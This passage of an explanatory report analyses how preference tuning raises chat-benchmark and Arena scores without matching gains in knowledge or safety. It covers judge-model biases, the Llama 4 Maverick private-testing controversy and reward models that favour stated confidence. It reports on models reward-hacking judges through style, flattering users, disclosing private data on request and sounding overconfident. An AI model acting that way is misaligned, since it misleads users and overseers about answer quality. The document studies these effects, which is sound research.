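| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The study shows gains on Arena-Hard out of proportion to any gain in substance, along with a loss of knowledge. It is not evidence that preference tuning made these models more harmful, because safety rose in all three pairs.

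The Magpie model changed the most. Its win rate against the same opponent rose from 18.0% to 40.8%, equivalent to about 199 points on the Arena's rating scale, while its knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The margins of error are about 0.5 points for knowledge and 0.3 for safety, so the knowledge losses are probably real, but the Tulu model's 0.4-point safety gain is borderline. The margin for instruction following is about 3.5 points, too wide to tell whether any of the three models got better or worse.

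One of the three safety gains is in doubt. An appendix table gives the UltraChat model a safety score of 46.8 after DPO instead of 48.5, which would be a fall of 1.1 points. The model's other scores after DPO are the same in both tables, so this looks like the same model. The appendix lists 48.5 for a model tuned with IPO, a variant of DPO, so someone may have copied a number from the wrong row. The two tables also give different Arena-Hard scores for the model before tuning (9.2 and 4.4).

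The appendix's comparison of five tuning methods on the UltraChat data is more important. All five raised the Arena-Hard score, to between 10.6 and 15.7. But with ORPO, which combines imitation and preference tuning in a single training objective, safety fell from 47.9 to 43.1 while knowledge rose slightly, from 23.2 to 23.6. This is roughly the reverse of what happened to the Magpie model under DPO. Someone who saw only the Arena-Hard scores could not have told whether a method had lowered safety or knowledge.

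Feuer and colleagues attribute the "unintuitive ranking" of the 8-billion-parameter Magpie model above GPT-4 to "verbose, didactic, blandly polite" answers, and call this "stylistic reward hacking". They don't say which version of GPT-4 they mean. It can't be the March 2023 version, which was the baseline and so scores 50% by construction, more than the Magpie model's 40.8%. The later GPT-4 Turbo releases scored well above the baseline, so the June 2023 version is the most likely candidate.

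A similar mismatch appeared among larger models. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with the Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. LiveBench and HELM, whose tests mostly have fixed answers, had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. With only eight models these figures are rough, and a 95% interval around 0.40 would run from about −0.4 to 0.9.

### Inside the safety and knowledge scores

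The combined safety score depends heavily on a few large benchmarks. Feuer and colleagues say they normalized their averages by test set size, and the reported margins of error are consistent with pooling all the questions. If they calculated the score this way, 45% of it comes from BBQ, a set of 58,500 questions that tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and 24% comes from SaladBench, a broad safety test. StrongREJECT, which tests compliance with harmful requests, contributes 310 of about 129,000 questions, or 0.2%.

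The Magpie model's five-point gain in safety is hard to interpret because an 11-point rise on BBQ alone would produce it, even if the model's handling of dangerous requests hadn't changed. The paper gives only the combined scores and refers readers to a code repository for individual benchmarks.

SOS-Bench also includes WMDP, a safety test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and counts wrong answers in the model's favor. A model that forgets some biology can therefore look safer. But WMDP makes up under 3% of the questions, too few to explain much of the Magpie result.

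World knowledge is a poor measure of honesty. Feuer and colleagues argue that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it, though they acknowledge that honesty takes more than knowledge. A model that knows less can still be honest by admitting what it doesn't know, and a knowledgeable one can mislead. More than half of the knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and another 30% come from a set of reasoning problems. The Magpie model's lower score means that it got about 400 more of the 22,550 questions wrong.

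Part of the drop of one or two points after DPO could come from a change in how the models presented their answers, rather than from lost knowledge. Most of the knowledge tests require an exact match with the expected answer, so a model can lose points by wrapping a correct answer in extra text. Feuer and colleagues found that such scores were very sensitive to how they laid out the conversation for a model. One Mistral model averaged 14.1 on LiveBench with one layout and 3.8 with another. They nevertheless attribute the drop after DPO to lost knowledge, and earlier work by Anthropic researchers had found similar losses in small models.

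### Style and the overall verdict

To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues rewrote its instructions. It now had to compare each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They repeated this with four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how closely the tested models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over the four judges.

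| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

There are several reasons to be careful about concluding that the judges' verdicts depended only on style. Feuer and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they write that judges implicitly favor completeness and style.

Each judge gave all its verdicts in one reply, so a good general impression of an answer could have influenced its marks on every criterion. Style came last in the list, just before the overall verdict. The winning answers also don't fit the definition of style, which was varied, conversational writing without long lists, generic introductions or "pat summaries". A sample answer from the top-scoring Magpie model opens by calling the user's question a fantastic idea, continues through seven headed sections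 of lists, and closes by promising a powerful chatbot and wishing the user good luck. If judges gave high style marks to answers like that, the marks probably reflected their overall impression more than the definition.

The correlations also compare whole models, from GPT-4 versions down to OPT-125M, a tiny 2022 model that struggles to write coherent text. Over such a range, better models tend to be better at everything, so most criteria will correlate with the overall score regardless of which ones affect the judge's score.

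The 0.727 correlation for safety is weak evidence of how the judge would weigh safety on prompts where it mattered. Arena-Hard's technical prompts rarely raise safety questions, the judge was told to call a tie when in doubt, and most models received nearly identical safety scores.

Verdicts on single answers support this reading. Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, looking for a few underlying quantities that could explain why verdicts on different criteria move together. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one factor, which they named "quality". The three factors they extracted accounted for only 4% of the variation in the safety verdicts. Feuer and colleagues call this troubling, but it would also be expected if most of the safety verdicts were ties and the rest were close to arbitrary.

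### Altering the answers

A second experiment gives better evidence about what causes a judge's verdict, because it changes one property of an answer and leaves the others roughly unchanged. Feuer and colleagues made four altered versions of the full set of answers from the Magpie model after DPO. GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers for three of them, with instructions to preserve the factual claims. For the fourth, the researchers themselves changed one important fact in each answer. GPT-4o mini then judged all the versions against the usual baseline.

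| Alteration | Loss of score | What a score of 40 would become |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive wording with a small vocabulary | 8% | 36.8 |
| One important fact wrong | 13% | 34.8 |
| As concise as possible | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% | 1.6 |

An answer with a planted error thus kept most of its score, while one with an obnoxious tone lost nearly all of it. But the two alterations differed greatly in size. In the published example, a user wants a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. The wrong version reverses one piece of advice, telling the user to make sure the data is *not* consistently formatted, and leaves dozens of correct lines unchanged. The sarcastic version is unpleasant from start to finish. A fairer comparison would have put errors throughout the answer, or sarcasm in only one line.

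The experiment shows that this judge was lenient toward an isolated error in a long answer. That is still a serious weakness, because the wrong sentence may be the one that matters most to the user.

Feuer and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the altered answers, so we don't know whether users would have judged them differently. Most people would presumably dislike the sarcastic version too. Wu and Aji had already found that human raters could be lenient toward factual errors, so the judge may have been lenient in the same way.

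Not every trick worked on the judge, GPT-4o mini. When Feuer and colleagues added real academic references to another model's answers to make them look authoritative, that model's score fell by 48% or 49%, depending on how they placed the references. The judge often called the citations unnecessary.

It is unclear how far these results apply to current judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models classify answers as right or wrong. Switching judges changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed instructions reduced leniency by 28.9 points, though overall accuracy rarely changed much. The 13% penalty for a factual error is therefore best read as a result for GPT-4o mini with one set of instructions.

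The same applies to the heavy penalty on short answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of judge models, found that their bias toward longer answers was below 0.011 under a single set of comparison instructions, although two judges in commercial use showed severe position bias. Arena-Hard has also changed. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the official configuration of version 2.0 uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge and adjusts for style.

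### The 2025 reanalysis of the criteria

Benjamin Feuer returned to the five criteria a year later with a partly different team. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked how much of a judge's overall verdict follows from its own verdicts on the criteria. They fitted a regression to individual judgments:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

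They also tried a more flexible version with squares and products of the criteria, and used whichever fitted better. The error would be small if a judge combined the five verdicts consistently.

The five criteria often left much of the variation in a judge's verdicts unexplained. The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% for the open reasoning model QwQ-32B and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. When QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without reasoning first, their shares rose to about 60% and 90%. But after Feuer, Tseng and colleagues converted the verdicts into ratings for whole models, the same criteria explained 99.8% of the variation.

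They conclude that the conversion hides uncertainty and makes the rankings look more trustworthy than they are. But averaging can produce the same pattern harmlessly. Suppose models' true average marks have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each style verdict and each overall verdict adds its own random error with a standard deviation of 1. For single answers, the correlation between the two verdicts is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2, so style explains only 4% of the variation. After averaging 1,000 verdicts per model, the correlation rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.001), or 0.996, because the random errors nearly cancel out.

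Unexplained variation in single verdicts therefore doesn't prove that a ranking is mostly noise, because random errors cancel out over many prompts. A consistent preference for something outside the criteria would not cancel out, and the regression can't separate the two. The calculation also weakens the original finding about style, because style scores and overall scores can correlate at 0.996 across models even when the judge's style and overall verdicts on the same answers are only weakly related.

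The reanalysis partly answers the objection that the judge gave all its verdicts in one reply. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues ran separate tests in which the judge considered only correctness, only conciseness or only style. The raw scores changed considerably, but the order of the models stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the single reply distorted the rankings on those three criteria. They did not test safety alone, so the objection still applies to safety, the criterion that matters most here.

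The rankings on most pairs of criteria also had correlations above 0.93, so replacing "correctness" with "style" would give nearly the same list of models. This repeats the earlier result with two different judges added, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same lead researcher and uses the same criteria.

### Truthfulness, bias and privacy after RLHF

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured models before and after preference tuning, but not on chat benchmarks. The study tuned four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, three from the Pythia series and Llama-7B, on about 100,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers. The researchers then trained one copy of it with DPO and another with PPO, the standard reinforcement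 learning algorithm for RLHF.

| Property | Measure | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Share of wrong actions that the model failed to call wrong | 56.8% → 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both |
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | Negligible | None |
| Stereotypes | Share of biased statements that the model agreed with | Below 40% → above 80% | Imitation |
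| Truthfulness | Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA | Down 25% | Imitation |
| Privacy | How often the model revealed details it had been told to keep private | Up 12% | PPO or DPO |

Only ethics clearly improved. These results look much worse than those from SOS-Bench, but the measures need closer examination.

The ethics and stereotype tests both used yes-or-no questions. In the ethics test, the model read 983 short descriptions of morally wrong actions and had to say whether each was wrong, so "yes" was always correct. In the stereotype test, it read 1,152 biased statements and had to say whether it agreed, so "yes" was always the biased answer. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would improve on the first test and get worse on the second. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that bias rose because the models tended to agree with users, but credit the ethics result to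 the training data. Adding some innocent actions to the ethics test would have shown whether the models had become better at recognizing wrongdoing.

The privacy result also fits a general increase in compliance. The model received a list of names and phone numbers with an instruction not to reveal them, and the user then asked for one of the numbers. A tuned model was more likely to do what the user had most recently asked, apparently because training on helpful answers favored the request over the earlier instruction.

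Toxicity hardly changed because the two training stages had opposite effects. About 5.7% of the preferred answers in the training data were highly toxic, according to an automatic detector, and the models learned some of that toxicity by imitating them. The share was higher among the rejected answers, at 8.6%, so training the models to favor the preferred answers over the rejected ones brought toxicity back down. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju also estimated which training examples had contributed most to each change, and they propose removing the most damaging ones before training.

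The loss of truthfulness is the result closest to the loss of knowledge on SOS-Bench, but most of it happened at an earlier stage of training. The SOS-Bench comparison began with models already trained to imitate examples, so the losses it found came from DPO. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju began with untuned models, and most of the loss of truthfulness came from training them to imitate answers that people had preferred, rather than from comparing preferred answers with rejected ones.

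They expect similar trends in larger models, but they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger and receive much more varied training. They also didn't test their tuned models on Arena-Hard or a similar benchmark, so we can't say that a preference score rose while truthfulness fell.

### Preference tuning with safety examples

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) got a far better harmlessness result from a model of the same generation. They started with a Llama-7B model trained only to follow ordinary instructions. For the preference stage, they mixed ordinary comparisons with about 10,800 pairs of answers to risky prompts, with one safe and one unsafe answer in each pair. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each version then complied with, at a setting that keeps answers nearly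 deterministic.

| Method | Requests like those in training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| Best of 16 answers, no tuning | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

(KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from individual answers labeled good or bad. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are sets of harmful prompts from other sources.)

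Every method reduced harmful compliance without making the models refuse everything. They declined at most 2.2% of harmless requests after tuning, compared with 1.1% to 1.3% before. Picking the best of 16 answers had a weak effect, even though it used the same reward model as PPO. If nearly all the answers to a request are harmful, there may be no safe one to pick.

Janiak and colleagues added the safety examples only during preference tuning, to isolate their effect, so the improvement can't be credited to preference tuning in general. UltraFeedback had no comparable safety component, which may explain why DPO changed two of the three SOS-Bench safety scores by less than a point.

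Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each answer complied with a harmful request. Three expert annotators checked its judgments and agreed with 98.4% of them, which is unusually strong support for an automatic safety score. Agreement on conciseness was only 63.2%. However, the annotators checked the safety judgments on answers from four larger open models, including the judge itself, and not from the tuned versions of Llama-7B. If those larger models rarely complied with harmful requests, most of the cases would have been easy to judge.

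Janiak and colleagues found that DPO and KTO held up best on factual accuracy when prompts were unlike those in training. This seems to contradict the knowledge losses on SOS-Bench, but the study's main measure had the judge model assess accuracy and completeness together against a reference answer. Both methods tended to make answers longer, and longer answers could score better on completeness without being more accurate. The annotators agreed with the judge on this measure 77.6% of the time.

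The DPO version complied least often with harmful requests on two of the three sets, and it also wrote long answers. Janiak and colleagues didn't run it on Arena-Hard, but a judge model biased toward long answers might well have scored it higher than the untuned version. Its chat score and harmlessness would then have risen together, because the developers had included examples of safe answers in the preference data.

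## Llama 4 Maverick and private testing in the Arena

Large developers also tune models to win human users' votes, and they can test versions in the Arena to find the one that wins most often. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for chat reached second place there, while the downloadable version ranked 32nd. Later that month, researchers published a detailed critique of the private testing that the Arena offers to developers.

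### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released Maverick on April 5, 2025, as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The announcement advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", a detail that was easy to miss. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the announcement that day in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and reported that Maverick was in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He then added a correction saying that the ranked model was not the one Meta had released.

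The Arena responded on April 8 with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It published more than 2,000 head-to-head results for public review and added the downloadable version to the site. It said that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that the Arena was changing its rules. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and described this one as a chat-optimized version that "also performs well on LMArena".

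By April 11, the Arena ranked the downloadable version separately. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) put it in 32nd place on April 12, but cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal. Even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fall of 30 places may therefore exaggerate how much less voters liked the released version.

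Critics mocked the experimental version's answers. Surge AI gives the example of a user who asks "what time is it?" A chat model without a clock can answer that honestly in one sentence, but Maverick avoided the question and produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis. A reader's comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog listed steps for winning Arena votes, starting with praising the user.

Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. For comparison, two human raters in the 2023 MT-Bench study disagreed 37% of the time when ties counted. But Surge AI sells human-labeled data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid visitors vote badly.

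### Meta's 27 private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* shows how much testing preceded Maverick's second place. Shivalika Singh and colleagues wrote the paper. They work at Cohere, which develops language models, and at several universities and research institutes. They began the study after a Cohere model seemed to appear in too few Arena comparisons, and they disclose that some of them had submitted models to the site.

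The Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues had to find the privately tested models on their own. From January to March 2025, their script opened about 150 comparisons a day and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. The Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, and the script voted only for ties as a further precaution.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 64 codenamed models were matched to ten organizations after 5,864 comparisons. Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the leaderboard for models that can read images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard and Amazon had seven. None of the identified models came from an academic lab. The counts are approximate because they depend on the models' descriptions of themselves, and for two of Meta's 27 the match rests on a single reply. The paper's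 conference abstract describes one provider that tested 27 private variants before making one model public in second place.

Most of Meta's variants identified themselves in a few words, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." The one codenamed "spider" called the question refreshingly direct, gave its name and maker, and said "No fluff," then wrote a long paragraph about its training data, computing hours and learning methods. Spider may not have been the version that ranked second, but it shows the kind of personality Meta was testing on voters.

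An effusive answer isn't necessarily false or dangerous, and neither Singh and colleagues nor the Arena reports measuring the experimental version's honesty or harmlessness. Outside testers couldn't download that version to run the usual safety tests, because Meta had released only the other one. Comparing the two on factual questions, sycophancy and harmful requests would have been especially useful, because they shared a name and a launch but differed in how much voters liked them. Without that comparison, the episode is evidence that a model was tuned to a leaderboard, but not that it became less safe.

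### How much the best of many variants gains

A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the highest-rated one can gain from luck as well as from real differences between them. Even if all the variants are equally good, their measured ratings will differ, because each depends on a limited sample of votes. If these errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the highest of ten ratings will be about 1.5s above the true value on average, and the highest of 27 about 2.0s above it.

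The size of s depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and no ties, the standard error of a model's win share is 0.5/√3000, or 0.9 percentage points. Near a 50% win share, one point on the Arena's scale corresponds to 0.144 percentage points of win share, so s is about 6.3 rating points. With 1,000 votes, s is about 11 points.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best | Rating points, 3,000 votes each | Rating points, 1,000 votes each |
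|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 14 | 25 |

The top models' scores are so close that 22 points gained by luck could lift one of them many places. This advantage shrinks after release, because new visitors vote on the chosen variant and the selection doesn't affect their votes. If the site pools 3,000 votes from before release with 27,000 from after, an excess of 13 points falls to about one.

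Real differences between variants don't shrink as votes accumulate. Suppose that the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure) and that each variant gets 3,000 votes. The measured ratings would then have a standard deviation of √(25² + 6.3²), or about 26, and the best of 27 variants would measure about 52 points above the average. Only about 3 of those points would come from luck, and the other 49 would remain however many new votes were collected.

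Those 49 points reflect a real user preference for the chosen variant. Users may prefer it because it is more often correct, or because it writes longer answers and compliments them. LMSYS estimated in 2024 that one standard deviation of extra length raised a score by nearly as much as this entire gain. Fresh votes correct for luck but not for a preference that all voters share. When Maverick reached second place, the Arena's main ranking did not yet adjust for style.

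Singh and colleagues tried private testing in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that can read images, without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which corresponds to an s of about 11, so identical copies would typically differ by about 12 points. The 17-point gap was not unusual, but a developer free to choose which score to publish would still have picked the higher one and moved up the ranking.

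They also entered two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects at least some real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

### Access to votes and training on them

Private testing also gives developers data on what people ask and which answers they vote for. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

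Several practices contributed to the gap. One OpenAI or Google model could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for a model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. Developers that hosted their own models saw every prompt those models received, but those whose models were hosted elsewhere often had to rely on public data or request a 20% sample. Testing more variants also gave developers more data. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

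"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that the Arena had effectively retired 205 of 243 public models by almost never showing them, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89% of fully open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model stops collecting data, so its rating is based on what users were asking before it was retired.

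Recent prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

To see what a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The copies differed only in the share of training examples that came from Arena comparisons. The rest came from a proprietary mix of instruction, math, coding and multilingual data. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

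| Share of training data from the Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain equivalent to about 200 points on the Arena's rating scale. Neither copy trained on Arena data improved on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The decline was small and did not grow steadily with the amount of Arena data, since the copy with the most lost only 0.6 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a difference that small could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that a model can improve greatly on Arena-Hard without gaining knowledge, but only weak evidence that Arena data makes a model less knowledgeable.

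Singh and colleagues interpret the result as overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of one test instead of a more general skill. But MMLU's multiple-choice questions measure something quite different from Arena-Hard's technical requests, so the model could have become better at such requests without learning new facts. It may also have picked up skills or style from the stronger models whose answers appear in Arena comparisons. Testing the three copies on similar technical tasks with checkable answers would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

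They call their estimate conservative because they didn't try to optimize the training and some developers probably have far more Arena data. Developers can also benefit from the data without training on it directly, for example by using it to decide how much coding or math to train on. Judge-scored benchmarks have cruder weaknesses too, and researchers have obtained high scores on them with answers unrelated to the question.

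### The Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers, promised some changes and disputed a list of claims. It also said the two sides were working together on amendments. The second version of the paper gives some idea of which objections Singh and colleagues accepted.

| Objection | Second version of the paper |
|---|---|
| Open models have a 40.9% share, not 8.8% | Gives separate figures for open-weight models (29.7%) and fully open-source models (8.9%) |
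| The claimed gain of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread | Uses simulated battles and finds about 50 points for 20 variants |
| Luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and fresh votes remove it | Still argues that choosing the best score inflates ratings |
| A lasting gain requires a better model, which a benchmark should help to find | Still argues that developers may be fitting their models to the Arena |
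| The scores of identical models differed within the margin of error | Prints the margins, but still calls the differences notable |
| Any developer can submit as many variants as capacity allows | Still describes a small group of preferred developers |
| The testing policy has been public since March 2024 | Still calls the policy unstated |
| The 112% gain was on Arena-Hard, not in the Arena | Attributes the gain to Arena-Hard in the abstract |

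Judging by these changes, Singh and colleagues accepted the criticism of the original simulation, added the missing margins of error and clarified where the 112% gain came from. The correction to the simulation is incomplete, because a summary box in the second version still gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, apparently left over from the first version.

The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Llama and Gemma are open-weight but not fully open source, because their developers don't publish everything needed to reproduce them. Adding the paper's open-weight and fully open-source categories gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.

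The estimates of the gain differ because the simulations behind them measured different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the Arena's position, objects that the original simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. The Arena's own simulation entered identical models, so it measured only luck. Its figure of 11 points for 50 variants is close to the 14 in the calculation above, which ignores ties. Singh and colleagues' revised figure of 50 points for 20 variants includes real differences, so it depends on how large they assumed those differences to be.

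LMArena is therefore right that luck can't account for a large and lasting lead. It then concludes that a lasting gain must come from a substantially better model, which assumes that "better" means "more popular with Arena visitors". LMArena says in the introduction to its platform that it is a positive thing when private testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences. That view is reasonable for qualities visitors can easily judge, such as tone or clarity. It is less convincing for factual accuracy, because visitors often can't tell when a confident answer is wrong.

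Both sides are partly right about whether the policy was unstated. LMSYS (2024) published rules on March 1, 2024 that let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. But LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules hadn't made this clear. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only when they asked the organizers about something else in November 2024.

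The charge of favoritism is harder to settle. LMArena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Cohere began private testing as part of the study, when it already knew the option existed. LMArena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This practice favors large developers even if the rules are the same for everyone.

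In its first replies to the criticism, the Arena stressed that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed with these replies. He thought they left the main complaint unanswered, because a developer could still test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest score. He wanted each top-ranked model to be listed with the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores.

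### The rules in late 2026

The Arena has since made private testing more transparent, but developers can still choose among many variants. LMArena's mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated plainly for the first time that all developers may test multiple variants before release. LMArena also introduced a public list of retired models and promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, starting in July 2025.

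On September 18, 2025, Arena began marking a score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has received enough fresh votes. This addresses lucky scores in private testing, because the fresh votes come after the developer has chosen which model to release. The rule is broader than the one LMArena had proposed in its reply, which would have applied only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel.

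Under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the Arena policy in force in late October 2026, developers may test as many variants as the system can handle. Each variant gets its own codename and stays in testing until it has at least 1,000 votes or its developer withdraws it. Arena then shares the results privately and removes the model. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, but it has adopted neither proposal.

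A separate rule addresses what happened with Maverick. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before the official release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make the model publicly available within two weeks. If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 30, 2026 version of the policy, contained nearly the same rules. It also let a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, for a publicly released model. The October text no longer mentions this option.

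Arena has also added rankings that don't rely directly on votes. According to its *Product Changelog*, AutoEvals, introduced on July 30, 2026, ranks models using reward models based on millions of user preferences. In principle, it could score a new variant before any visitor has seen it, which would make the most popular variant much easier to find.

Two other additions measure qualities that voters can miss. Since July 14, 2026, the Arena has ranked models by the factual accuracy of their answers. Its Alignment Index, introduced on October 8, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. It tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive reports that a task is complete. The index is a separate leaderboard, so a poor score on it doesn't lower a model's rating from votes.

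## Preference tuning and overconfident answers

Many raters can't tell when a confident answer is wrong. If they reward confidence whether or not it is justified, preference tuning will produce models that sound surer than they should.

Researchers usually measure a model's confidence from its answer probabilities or from a number it states. Most users see neither, so a method that improves these numbers may not change the wording users rely on.

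### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into confidence groups, or bins, often ten of them:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all bins. The table shows the calculation for an invented set of 20 answers in two bins.

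| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 9 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 8 | 4 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, so the model's confidence is off by 13 percentage points on average.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is uninformative. If the same model had claimed 65% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be zero, because 13 of the 20 answers are right, but users would have no way to tell which ones to doubt. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.63 for the answers in the table, while claiming 65% confidence every time would give 0.5, the level of chance.

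### Calibration before and after tuning

GPT-4 provided the best-known early evidence that post-training can damage calibration. In 2023, OpenAI published the model's calibration on part of MMLU, based on the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. Post-training included RLHF, but OpenAI didn't report how much of the change came from each stage. GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA rose considerably after RLHF, so the model got better at avoiding popular misconceptions while its probabilities became less reliable.

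Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which tuning turns raters' mild preference into a near-certain choice by the model. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one letter even when that answer is wrong.

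The researchers describe poor calibration as universal among preference-tuned models, but they chose their four test models partly because those models were badly calibrated. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B, which turned out to be reasonably well calibrated.

The problem may also start before preference tuning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that training a model to imitate example answers significantly worsened its calibration, while three subsequent rounds of RLHF had little further effect. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju found a similar pattern for truthfulness, which fell mostly during imitation training.

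### The reward model's preference for confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) traced part of models' overstated confidence to reward models. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. They made two copies of an answer and added a line at the end of each stating its confidence from 0 to 10. One copy got a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3.

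The reward models consistently preferred the copy of an answer with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. The copies were otherwise identical, so the confidence score must have caused the preference. When Leng and colleagues gave the worse answer in each pair a high confidence score and the better one a low score, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

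The training data for reward models rarely includes confidence scores, so the models have little chance to learn that only good answers should come with high confidence. Leng and colleagues propose two remedies.

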